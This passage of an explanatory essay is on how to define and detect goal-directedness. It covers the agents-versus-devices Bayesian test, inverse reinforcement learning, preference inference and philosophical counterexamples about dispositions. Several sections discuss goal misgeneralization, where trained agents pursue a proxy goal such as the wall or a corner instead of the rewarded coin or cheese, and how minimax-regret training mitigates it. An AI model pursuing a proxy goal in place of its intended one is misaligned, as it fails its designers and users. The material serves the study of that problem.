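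Any system can be described either as pursuing a goal or as following a mechanism, so we should choose the more useful description. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a thrown stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo can play well using only a network that reacts to the current board without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of that network than a mechanical one, which requires an enormous list of numbers.

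To make this comparison precise, Orseau and colleagues considered a system that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared two sets of models.

The first set contains one goal-seeker for each balloon. For each goal-seeker, the observer works out the best moves towards its balloon from every square. A goal-seeker makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, which allows for mistakes. Since nobody knows ε in advance, the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1.

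The second set contains rules that depend only on the system's last move and on what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 possible contexts. A rule without exceptions assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, such rules. Orseau and colleagues also allow for exceptions by learning from the run how often each move occurs in each context.

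Each set assigns a probability to the moves the system made. If the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D),

where G is the average probability that the goal-seekers assign to the moves, and D is the average probability that the rules assign to them.

### A small calculation

Suppose a corridor runs two squares right, two up and two right again, ending at a red balloon. The system has just moved right to reach its starting square, and the other three balloons are behind it. It then makes six moves.

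If it follows the corridor to the red balloon, all six moves are best moves for that goal. A goal-seeker with error rate ε would make them with probability (1 − ε)⁶, which averages 1/7 over all values of ε. For each of the other balloons, all six moves are mistakes. Each step has three possible mistakes, so the average probability is (1/3)⁶ × 1/7, or about 0.0002. The average over the four goals is G = 0.0359.

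For the rules, each of the four possible moves has a probability of 1/4 the first time a context occurs. If the system keeps making the same move in that context, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The system moves right twice with an empty square in front of it, which contributes 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10. Its other four moves each occur in a new context and contribute 1/4 each. The product is D = 1/2,560, or about 0.0004, so the probability that the system is an agent is 0.0359 / (0.0359 + 0.0004), or about 0.99.

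We can do the same for two systems that never get past the first corner. One keeps pushing to the right, against the wall. The other tries to go up, but its "up" control is broken.

| System | Attempted moves | G | D | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the balloon | Right, right, up, up, right, right | 0.0359 | 0.0004 | 0.99 |
| Presses against the wall | Right six times | 0.0002 | 0.0029 | 0.06 |
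| Has a broken control | Right twice, then up four times | 0.0359 | 0.0013 | 0.97 |

The last two systems spend the same time in the same squares, and neither reaches the balloon, so an observer who recorded only their positions could not tell them apart. Their attempted moves show that one is trying to follow the corridor and the other probably isn't.

The high probability for the system with the broken control depends on the assumption that the system believes the control works, because otherwise going up would not be its best move. This belief becomes less plausible with each failed attempt. The general theory in *Agents and Devices* allows an agent to have an imperfect picture of its environment and to learn, but the goal-seekers in the experiments knew the grid perfectly.

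### Which paths looked goal-directed

Orseau and colleagues moved the system along various paths and calculated a score for each set of models. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the set assigned to the moves, so a lower score means a better prediction. A score lower by 1 means the probability was about 2.7 times higher, and a score lower by 10 means it was about 22,000 times higher.

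| Path | Score for goal-seekers | Score for rules | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 37.5 | 18.0 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon by a slow route | 72.0 | 83.5 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 45.6 | 20.1 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 144.1 | 141.6 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the goal-seekers predicted it about 100,000 times better than the rules did. This supports the claim that a system can reveal a goal without pursuing it efficiently.

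Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Goal-seekers with a fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the rules at 64.5 (lower is better). Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change during the run, with changes becoming less likely over time, and the goal-seekers' score improved to 30.3. The cat that abandons the mouse for salmon could count as an agent in the same way. Allowing changes of goal can therefore reclassify a device as an agent even though its behaviour is the same.

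### Applying the test to goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues used this comparison in their definition of goal misgeneralization to decide whether a policy was still acting capably. They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed to imitate four kinds of policy.

| Policy imitated | Score for goal-seekers | Score for rules | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
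| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

As the definition requires, the policy that goes to the old position counts as an agent, and the one that gets stuck counts as a device. But the paths were chosen to be clear examples. Each of the three agents always took the shortest path to its destination. The stuck policy was assumed to have memorized a single path, so from a new starting point it moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed that path, which it then followed.

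The stuck policy's scores show that the "device" label can apply even when the rules predict a policy's moves poorly. Guessing each of 50 moves with a probability of 1/4 would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The rules did about as well as guessing, and the goal-seekers slightly worse. Neither set of models explained the behaviour, so we should not conclude that the policy was following a rule from the list. It may have had no goal, or a goal that neither set of models could represent.

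### Dependence on goals, rules and priors

Returning to the system that reached the red balloon, we can see how much its probability of 0.99 depends on the observer's choices.

- If the observer leaves the red balloon off the list of goals, the probability falls to 0.33.
- If the list contains 100 equally likely goals, with the other 99 all behind the system, it falls to 0.81.
- If the observer adds the rule "follow the corridor", which predicts every move correctly, and gives it a tenth of the weight among the rules, it falls to 0.26.
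- If the observer initially thinks that only one system in a hundred is an agent, it falls to 0.48.

The last choice matters less when the evidence is strong. For the policy that went to the old position, the scores differ by about 16, which means odds of roughly eight million to one. Few reasonable initial opinions would outweigh that, but a better list of rules could. The wall-following path might have looked more like an agent's if the list had included goals about walls as well as balloons.

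Allowing every rule that a computer program could express, and giving shorter programs more weight, does not remove the need to choose a list. "Work out the best move towards the red balloon and make it" is also a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Once the device models include a program that can do this for any goal, they can imitate every agent, and the agent description can never outperform them by more than a fixed factor, however long the observer watches.

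Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which raises the penalty for imitating an agent. This creates the opposite problem, because the goal-seekers' planning isn't penalized and everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalizing complicated goals more heavily, for example by doubling the penalty for each bit in a goal's description. They give no independent reason for that particular penalty.

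*Agents and Devices* accepts that the result depends on the observer, and calls its definition of agency relative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Bedau rejects the related view that a system has a goal only if people care about the outcome, because undiscovered organisms presumably have goals too. His objection does not apply to *Agents and Devices*, where the result depends on the observer's models and priors but not on whether anyone cares about the outcome. Two observers with the same models and priors will get the same result for the same moves.

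Choosing those models is much harder outside a small grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally difficult to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. They did not carry it out for the coin game. They concluded that the game agent had kept its abilities because they saw it cross new levels, avoid the obstacles and reach the far end.

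## When several goals fit the same behaviour

An observer may know that a system is capably pursuing some goal but still be unable to tell which one. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouching at a mousehole would go after a mouse if one came out, but it would also go after a bowl of cream if someone put one nearby. Tugby explains that if the first fact makes mice a goal of the crouching, the second makes cream one too. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

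Offering the cat a mouse or some cream shows what it likes to eat, but not why it is crouching at this hole. To find that out, we could let the cat watch the mouse move to a different hole. The cat should follow if it was waiting for the mouse, and stay if it was waiting for the cream its owner often brings to that spot. But a cat that wanted any food, and had learned that mice were the food it was most likely to get, would also follow, so we would need another test to tell whether the cat wanted the mouse in particular or just food.

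A *distinguishing shift* is a change of situation in which two candidate goals call for different behaviour. The mouse's move is a distinguishing shift between mice and cream, but not between mice and food in general.

### Separating the coin, the wall and moving right

Three candidate goals fit the game agent's behaviour in ordinary levels: reaching the coin, reaching the right-hand wall, and getting as far right as possible. Suppose we put the coin on a ledge above the usual path, so the agent won't touch it by accident, and let the agent pass through the wall to open ground behind it.

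| Candidate goal | Coin beside a solid wall | Coin on a ledge, solid wall | Coin on a ledge, permeable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Ends at the right | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| Reach the wall | Ends at the right | Ends at the wall | Ends at the wall |
| Get as far right as possible | Ends at the right | Ends at the wall | Goes through the wall |

The second level separates the coin from the other two goals. The third level separates all three, but only if the observer records which of three outcomes happened. An observer who recorded only whether the agent went through the wall could not tell the coin goal from the wall goal.

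In general, k tests with two possible outcomes each can separate at most 2ᵏ candidates. Each test doubles the number of possible patterns of results, and candidates that predict the same pattern can't be separated. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't raise this limit, because there are still only 2ᵏ possible sequences of results.

Two yes-or-no tests could therefore separate four candidates, the fourth being that the agent merely presses the right button and jumps over obstacles. The first test is whether the agent goes through the permeable wall in the third level above. For the second, we put a barrier in front of the agent that is too high to jump. The only route over it starts to the left, and the coin is in a dead end even farther left. The test is whether the agent reaches the right-hand end.

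| Candidate | Goes through the permeable wall? | Reaches the right-hand end by the detour? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | No | No |
| Reach the wall | No | Yes |
| Get as far right as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Press right and jump | Yes | No |

Each candidate predicts a different pattern of results on these two tests, so no other pair could distinguish the candidates better. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained went through the permeable wall, which rules out all but the last two candidates.

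Most series of tests are much less efficient. A hundred tests that each put the coin on a different ledge would not distinguish the goal of reaching the wall from the goal of getting as far right as possible. Real agents also make mistakes, so each test needs several runs.

No finite series of tests can eliminate every alternative. "Get as far right as possible unless the sky is green" predicts the same behaviour as the third candidate in every level tested so far, if none of them had a green sky. People disagree about which tests are legitimate, but even if they agreed, the results would only narrow a list of candidates that somebody had drawn up beforehand.

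### Distinguishing levels in training

Training faces a similar problem, because rewards can teach an agent to prefer the coin to the wall only in levels where pursuing the wall earns it less reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define such levels exactly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare a true goal R, which the engineers reward, with a proxy goal. For a policy π in a level θ, let V(π, θ) be the expected total reward under the true goal, with later rewards counting for less.

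A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible reward under the true goal:

V(π, θ) < max V(π′, θ) − C,

where the maximum is over all policies π′.

The constant C sets how much reward an agent must lose by pursuing the wrong goal before a level counts as distinguishing. Suppose the best possible reward is 1. If an agent that runs to the wall misses the coin, it loses 1, and the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 1. If running to the wall only delays the agent and reduces its reward by 0.05, the level is distinguishing for C = 0.01 but not for C = 0.1. With C = 0.1, such a level falls into neither category.

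These definitions classify a level by whether the reward could discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy goal, not by whether an observer could learn anything from the agent's behaviour. Suppose a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching some cheese, and the proxy goal is reaching the top-left corner. If walls seal off the cheese, no policy earns any reward, so the level is non-distinguishing. An observer might still learn a lot from seeing whether the mouse heads for the corner or searches around the sealed-off cheese.

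A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is an increase in the proportion of C-distinguishing levels, from α during training to a larger β afterwards. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The most worrying shifts have α close to 0 and β close to 1, because the agent then has almost no experience of the levels it will mostly face after training.

For example, suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of training levels (α = 0.01) and 90 per cent of later levels (β = 0.9). If C = 0.5, some policy always pursues the proxy goal and loses more than 0.5 in every distinguishing level. In training it loses nothing in 99 per cent of levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. In the later levels its average loss is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that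 if training accepts any policy within ε of the best average reward, and α is at most ε, it can accept a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal and later falls more than βC short of the best average. The theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Training on levels with high regret

If distinguishing levels are too rare for an agent to learn from, engineers can train the agent on them more often. They may not know which levels these are, but an agent pursuing the wrong goal will have high *regret* in them. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent earns in a level and the most any policy could earn there.

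The goal of *minimax expected regret* is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, where an adversary picks the mixture of levels on which each policy's regret is highest. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy does as well as possible in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore earns an average reward within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the allowed levels. This guarantee requires the allowed levels to include those where the agent will later be used, and the reward to be correct in all of them.

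Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes. During training, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner in one task and on a dish in another. The third task was a version of the keys and chests game. The researchers varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. One training method drew levels at random. Others kept a store of levels in which the agent's estimated regret was high and trained on those more often. The most flexible of these, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the stored levels.

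In the corner task and in keys and chests, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy goal unless about 10 per cent or more of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task with 1 per cent. ACCEL was robust on all three tasks, at every proportion tested above zero, when a separate program supplied it with the best possible reward in each level.

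Engineers usually cannot calculate the best possible reward. When ACCEL estimated it from the highest reward the agent had earned so far in a level, ACCEL did worse than random sampling on the keys-and-chests task. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated their regret there.

An adversary that looked only for low rewards could not replace a regret-based one. In the corner task, such an adversary filled about 80 per cent of its store with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. Every policy earns the same reward in those mazes, so regret is zero and a regret-based method would not favour keeping them.

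Training longer on random levels helped a little. In the dish task, when 0.1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy goal as training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower proportions, even 1,500 million steps on random levels did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

The dish task also shows that when training barely distinguishes two goals, the way engineers present a situation can influence which one an agent acquires. Six grids in the agent's input marked the position of the dish, and only one marked the position of the cheese. When only one grid marked the dish, all the methods were fairly robust even with few levels that distinguished the goals.

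If an agent passes these tests, we can rule out any proxy goal that would have made it fail. But some agents in the corner task still did badly when the cheese was in particular positions, even though they did well when it was elsewhere.

### What inverse reinforcement learning can identify

An observer can try to infer a reward for every state from the system's behaviour, rather than list candidate goals. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work used data from a single fixed environment. Many rewards can explain behaviour in one environment, as with the coin beside the wall.

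Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two sources of this uncertainty. Some of it is *representational*. An agent makes the same choices if we multiply all its rewards by a positive number or add the same amount to each. A constant reward also makes every behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out. The rest is *experimental*. Two rewards may lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere, so observing the agent in new environments can distinguish them.

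They proved that an experimenter with complete control over how actions lead from one state to another can eliminate the experimental uncertainty with few environments. The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state, that the agent always acts optimally, and that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state.

The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or move to the other one in its pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is at least as rewarding, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If the agent accepts a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best state but refuses one with a 50 per cent chance,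 the reward for its current state lies between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Each new environment can halve this range.

With 1,000 states, this takes about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to measure every other reward to within 0.01. In general, the number of environments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. This is consistent with the 2ᵏ limit because each environment contains a separate test for every state or pair of states, and so has far more than two possible outcomes.

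Amin and Singh regard such complete control as unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze. One of the maze's 100 squares was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward for any square.

| How the experimenter chose mazes | Number of mazes | Largest error, on average |
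|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | More than 5 |
| Random mazes, better of two methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Mazes chosen to rule out the most remaining rewards | 16 | 0.97 |
| Mazes chosen to rule out the most remaining rewards | 25 | 0.27 |

These results give good reason to choose tests deliberately, but they are harder to apply to a trained agent. A simulated agent that always acts optimally works out the best route through any new maze, while the game agent learned its policy under one set of rules. If we changed what its buttons did, it would probably blunder, and an observer who assumed it was acting optimally would mistake the blunders for preferences.

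### Rewards that no environment can separate

If rewards can depend on moves between states, some differences between reward functions will never affect an optimal agent's behaviour, however we change the environment. The standard example is *potential-based shaping*. We assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward's value for each step it has to wait.

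Suppose γ is 0.9, a ledge has a potential of 5, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. Stepping onto the ledge earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. Stepping off one step later loses 5 points, which are worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, at the time of stepping on, so the two cancel. Staying on the ledge doesn't help, because the agent loses 0.5 points for every extra step there, and even an agent that stays forever loses its whole bonus.

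The same thing happens along any path. When we add up the discounted bonuses, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for that of the starting state, s₀. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. (If the game ends, we must give the final state a potential of 0.) So the bonuses give an optimal agent no reason to change its behaviour. This result doesn't depend on how actions lead from one state to another, so changing the walls or the controls cannot reveal the bonuses, though changing the discount factor could.

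Amin and Singh's theorem covers rewards that depend on a single state, so shaping does not contradict it. A shaping bonus can meet that condition for all possible moves only if every state has the same potential, and then the bonus is a constant.

An optimal agent behaves the same in every situation with or without the ledge bonus, so a behavioural account gives no reason to say that the bonus changes its goal. By contrast, an agent trying to reach the coin would sometimes behave differently from one trying to reach the wall. The bonus does affect agents that look only one step ahead, which would run to the ledge for the 4.5 points because they would not foresee the penalty for leaving.

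### Assumptions about rationality

What we can infer about a system's goal from its behaviour depends on how well we assume it pursues goals. Imagine a corridor with a red balloon at the right-hand end and a blue one at the left, and a system that moves right six times. If we average over all error rates from 0 to 1, as Orseau and colleagues did, the probability of these six moves is 1/7 whether the system wants the red balloon or the blue one, because the average includes systems that nearly always move the wrong way. If we assume instead that the error rate is at most one half, the odds become 127 to 1 in favour of red.

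*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this problem is completely general. It models a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the person's policy π in every situation still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

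Every possible reward belongs to such a pair, because some planner ignores its reward and always produces π. At least four kinds of pair therefore fit the same behaviour:

- a plausible planner and a plausible reward
- the same two reversed, so that the person wants the opposite but acts as if trying to avoid it
- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward that is always zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else

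More observations cannot help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. Choosing the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it, does not help much either. Given any pair, a short addition to its program can recover π by applying the planner to the reward, and another can turn π into either of the last two pairs, so neither of those can be much more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing both signs also takes only a short addition, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Penalizing slow programs as well does not solve the problem, because the planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy itself.

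This argument applies to any programming language in which the additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the plausible pair is considerably more complex than the last two, because it has to specify the size of each human bias and settle disputed questions about rationality. They call this a conjecture, and their evidence for it is mostly qualitative. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives no good reason to prefer the plausible pair to its reverse.

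Inferring preferences may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a minimal set.

The generalization criterion already contains assumptions of this kind. Its standard of success excludes the reversed pair, since a system that nearly always defeats its supposed goal does not keep pursuing it. Its limit on admissible goals excludes the reward for following one's own policy. The planner that ignores rewards corresponds to the conclusion that the system has no goal. None of these exclusions follows from behaviour alone, but we can defend them by our reason for ascribing goals, which is to learn what a system's abilities will bring about. For that purpose, "it wants to go left but always goes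 right" adds nothing to "it wants to go right".

This defence is less convincing for people, because they make systematic mistakes about things that matter to them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods like chocolate and wine. An observer who assumed that the buyers were competent would infer that people with certain numbers valued chocolate more. To avoid this conclusion, we have to assume that the numbers are irrelevant to what chocolate is worth to them. That assumption seems easy to defend, but many other biases are harder to separate from tastes.

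Another way to separate the pairs is to look at how a system reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. Suppose we could read the program Alice follows. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. We could then tell what she wants, but only if we knew that the quantity in the program was her estimate of her chance of winning.

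## Counterexamples to persistence as a definition

We might learn what Alice wants by reading her program when we can't learn it from her behaviour. This suggests that her behaviour may only be evidence of what she wants. Persistence across changed situations could likewise be evidence of a goal rather than what it means to have one. If persistence is the definition, every system with a goal must persist in pursuing it, and any outcome a system persists towards must be one of its goals.

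Tugby looks for such systems by comparing goals with *dispositions*, properties such as fragility and solubility that concern what a thing would do. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, just as a cat can be waiting for a mouse that never appears. Some philosophers have tried to define dispositions using *counterfactuals*, statements about what would happen if things were different. In the simplest version, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Similarly, catching a mouse is the cat's goal if and only if the cat would persistently pursue and catch a mouse if one appeared. Critics found counterexamples to such definitions of goals at least a decade before philosophers found similar ones for dispositions.

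### Goals that the test removes

A wire can be live even if no current would flow through a conductor that touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined connecting a live wire to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live until that instant, so "live" can't be defined by whether current would flow on contact. Martin called the machine an electro-fink, and philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes a disposition when someone tests for it.

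In Nissen's example of a goal that vanishes when tested, a person wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. She may already be walking towards the door with the key in her hand. If an observer tests her with a frightening lock, she will stop, and the observer may wrongly conclude that she never wanted to open the door.

The frightening lock is only one shift, so if she would open most other doors, giving up at this one is an occasional failure. But some people would also give up if the key was stiff or someone was watching. Okasha observes that people often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else. When an action fails, sometimes they try another means to the same end, and sometimes they change their goal or give up. He concludes that we probably count human actions as goal-directed because they come from a mental representation of the goal, not because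 they resemble how a thermostat works.

Fleeting goals are a stronger objection to requiring persistence than to requiring plasticity. When a person briefly has the goal of reaching a door, her behaviour is plastic, because she would walk left if the door were on the left. But she would not put up with much difficulty to reach it.

A definition can also allow for giving up. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require a goal-directed action to end in success, continued persistence or "coherent abandonment". Someone who turns back because she learns that the room is empty would presumably qualify. Someone who turns back at the sight of a lock is a less clear case. We cannot decide it by asking whether turning back made sense given her goal if the definition is supposed to tell us what her goal was.

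### Holding inner properties fixed

The philosopher David Lewis noticed that finks usually work by changing something inside the object. In 1997 he proposed that an object has a disposition if it would give the response after receiving the stimulus and keeping the relevant inner property for long enough. The electro-fink is then irrelevant because it removes the property that made the wire live.

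Tugby applies this proviso to goals. The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if the cat would catch one that appeared, provided that it kept certain psychological and physical properties in the meantime. The cat can therefore have this goal even though it would forget the mouse if its owner offered it salmon. The person at the door also counts as having her goal, because she would open the door if she kept her resolve, and so does Nissen's weightlifter, because he would lift the weight if his muscle stayed intact.

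This works only if we can say which properties to hold fixed. If we choose "her goal of opening the door", the definition is circular. If we hold her whole state of mind fixed, she cannot notice the lock, because noticing it would change that state. We need to fix only the properties that make up her goal, but to do that we must already know which properties those are.

An agent whose network is frozen after training may still change which outcome it pursues. Playing a level cannot change what the network has learned, but if the agent has a memory of earlier screens, the contents of that memory still change as it plays. This could switch the agent from pursuing one outcome to another halfway through a level. Freezing the memory too would prevent the switch, but it would also stop the agent from keeping track of where it has been.

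### Interference from outside

Something can also block a disposition without changing the object. In Alexander Bird's example, a pile of uranium would undergo a chain reaction above a certain mass, but boron rods absorb the radiation. The uranium keeps its inner properties, so Lewis's proviso does not exclude this counterexample. Philosophers call the rods an *antidote*.

Goals can have antidotes as well. In Tugby's version of Ehring's bird of prey example, the bird tries to kill its prey but only wounds them because they cast unusual shadows that disorient it. This can happen without any change inside the bird.

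In 1976 Andrew Woodfield considered a way to repair such definitions, though he did not defend them himself. The repaired definition requires only that the behaviour would have ended in the outcome if there had been no obstacles. The bird can then still have the goal of killing even if shadows mislead it. Woodfield also counted the absence of an essential condition as an obstacle.

Again, we cannot list every obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition makes any outcome a goal of any system. A stone on a beach would have the goal of reaching the Moon, because it would get there if nothing prevented it. The obstacles would include gravity and the lack of an essential condition, such as a rocket.

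We can avoid this result by describing the obstacles beforehand without mentioning the outcome. "The bird kills its prey when the light is even and the wind is low" could be false, so it is informative about the bird. But it leaves out some obstacles, such as a thorn in the bird's foot. If we add the missing obstacle after each failure, the claim gradually becomes trivial again.

A family of shifts avoids the need to list every obstacle if the observer chooses it before watching the system. Manley and Wasserman's proposal, which counts responses in a suitable proportion of cases, also avoids this need. Tugby considers the proposal one of the more promising ideas in the debate about dispositions, but notes that the philosopher Barbara Vetter has raised a worry about triviality for it too.

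### Persistence without the goal

Persistence might also occur without the goal. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes a distinctive noise when struck. The noise annoys a neighbour so much that he tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, but only because of the neighbour. Philosophers call such a factor a *mimicker*.

Shah and colleagues' agent that followed its partner around coloured spheres is a similar case. Replacing the partner showed that the agent had been following the partner, just as removing the neighbour would show that the dish is not fragile.

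Ehring's bird is a harder case when the cause of its failure is internal. Suppose the bird wants to kill its prey, but a built-in flaw in its strike means that it only wounds them, whatever the setting. Tugby treats this as a case in which the bird behaves as if wounding were its goal. Changing the light or the landscape would not reveal that it wants to kill.

An observer could still see what the bird does after wounding a pigeon. Mayr described a goal-directed process as one that stops when it reaches its endpoint. If the bird always leaves after the first wound, a defender of a behavioural account can therefore deny that it wanted to kill. Someone who thinks goals lie inside the system will reply that the bird may have wanted the pigeon dead and believed that it was.

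Changing the definition to handle one of these two groups of counterexamples makes it handle the other worse. If we excuse more failures, we can recognize the goals of timid people and disoriented birds, but we also attribute goals to more systems that merely happen to reach an outcome. If we require more persistence, we exclude those systems but must also deny that many people have the goals they seem to have.

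### Goals as powers

Many philosophers responded to the counterexamples by giving up on defining dispositions. They now treat fragility as a *power*, a real property of the glass that explains why it would break if struck. Tugby explores treating goals the same way. On this view, the cat would chase a mouse because it has the goal of catching one. This counterfactual is evidence of the goal, but it can be false while the cat still has the goal if something interferes.

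Treating goals as powers accounts for goals that nobody reaches, since a power can exist without ever producing its effect. Philosophers disagree about what directs a power at one effect rather than another. Some compare this directedness to the way a thought can be about something that does not exist. Others describe it as a relation between properties, such as fragility and breaking, and still others treat it as a basic fact that needs no further explanation.

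We would still need to distinguish the cat's goal from the solubility of salt. Tugby suggests that goals are plastic and persistent powers of complex systems. This leaves open how plastic and persistent a power has to be. If very little is enough, most powers may count as goal-directed, a result that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright seems willing to accept.

Tugby also acknowledges that it is unclear whether powers can account for impossible goals. People have spent years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is provably impossible. They clearly had a goal, but it is hard to see how anyone could have the power to construct such a square.

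Even if goals are powers, we still have reason to move the coin and watch the agent, because we find out which powers something has by testing it under different conditions.

### Goals as inner representations

Okasha thinks the failures of behavioural definitions give us reason to look inside the system. A salmon can swim towards the stream where it was born even if that stream has dried up, so its goal cannot depend on a signal from the stream or on reaching it. He argues that the best candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps bring about the process. For example, the system could compare the represented state with its actual state and then act to change the actual state.

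This gives plausible answers in several of the hard cases. The person at the door represented it as unlocked before the lock frightened her. The bird represents its prey as dead, even though its strikes only wound. People trying to square the circle represent a result they will never obtain. The representation need not be conscious, because cognitive scientists already explain perception and movement using representations that people are not aware of.

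Nagel objected to an earlier theory of this kind, in which an inner program encodes the goal. He pointed out that we usually cannot see any such program, so we must be judging goals by something else. Okasha replies that this confuses how we find out that a process is goal-directed with what makes it so. Doctors diagnosed infections from fevers long before they could see bacteria, but the fever was only a symptom. Persistence could likewise be evidence that a system represents an outcome.

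Persistence may be fallible evidence of a goal. Okasha cites work suggesting that *Portia* spiders make their detours by following a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, without planning. Cross and colleagues think the spiders do plan. But if the simpler explanation is right, a spider can reach its prey by many different routes without representing any of them.

Defining goals by representation also has trouble covering everything biologists have called goal-directed. A tadpole reliably becomes a frog despite many disturbances, but for this to count as goal-directed, its genes would have to represent the adult frog, which is controversial. Tugby doubts that simple systems can literally have representations. Okasha accepts that if these processes share no suitable inner feature, we should conclude that they do not form a natural kind. We may group them together only because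 they remind us of someone pursuing a goal.

Another difficulty is explaining why an inner state represents one outcome rather than another. A thermostat dial set to 20 seems to represent 20 degrees, which would explain why a faulty thermostat that holds the room at 25 still has the goal of 20. But if the dial represents 20 degrees only because that setting normally brings rooms to 20 degrees, we are again relying on behaviour in normal conditions and must decide which conditions are normal. If it represents 20 degrees because the manufacturer printed that number beside the setting, the explanation does not apply to trained agents, whose inner states have no such labels.

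### What robust success reveals about an agent

Even if persistence is only evidence of something inside a system, we can ask what strong enough persistence would prove. People often cite a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby as showing that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, a function that could be trivial, and they set out to prove a stronger result.

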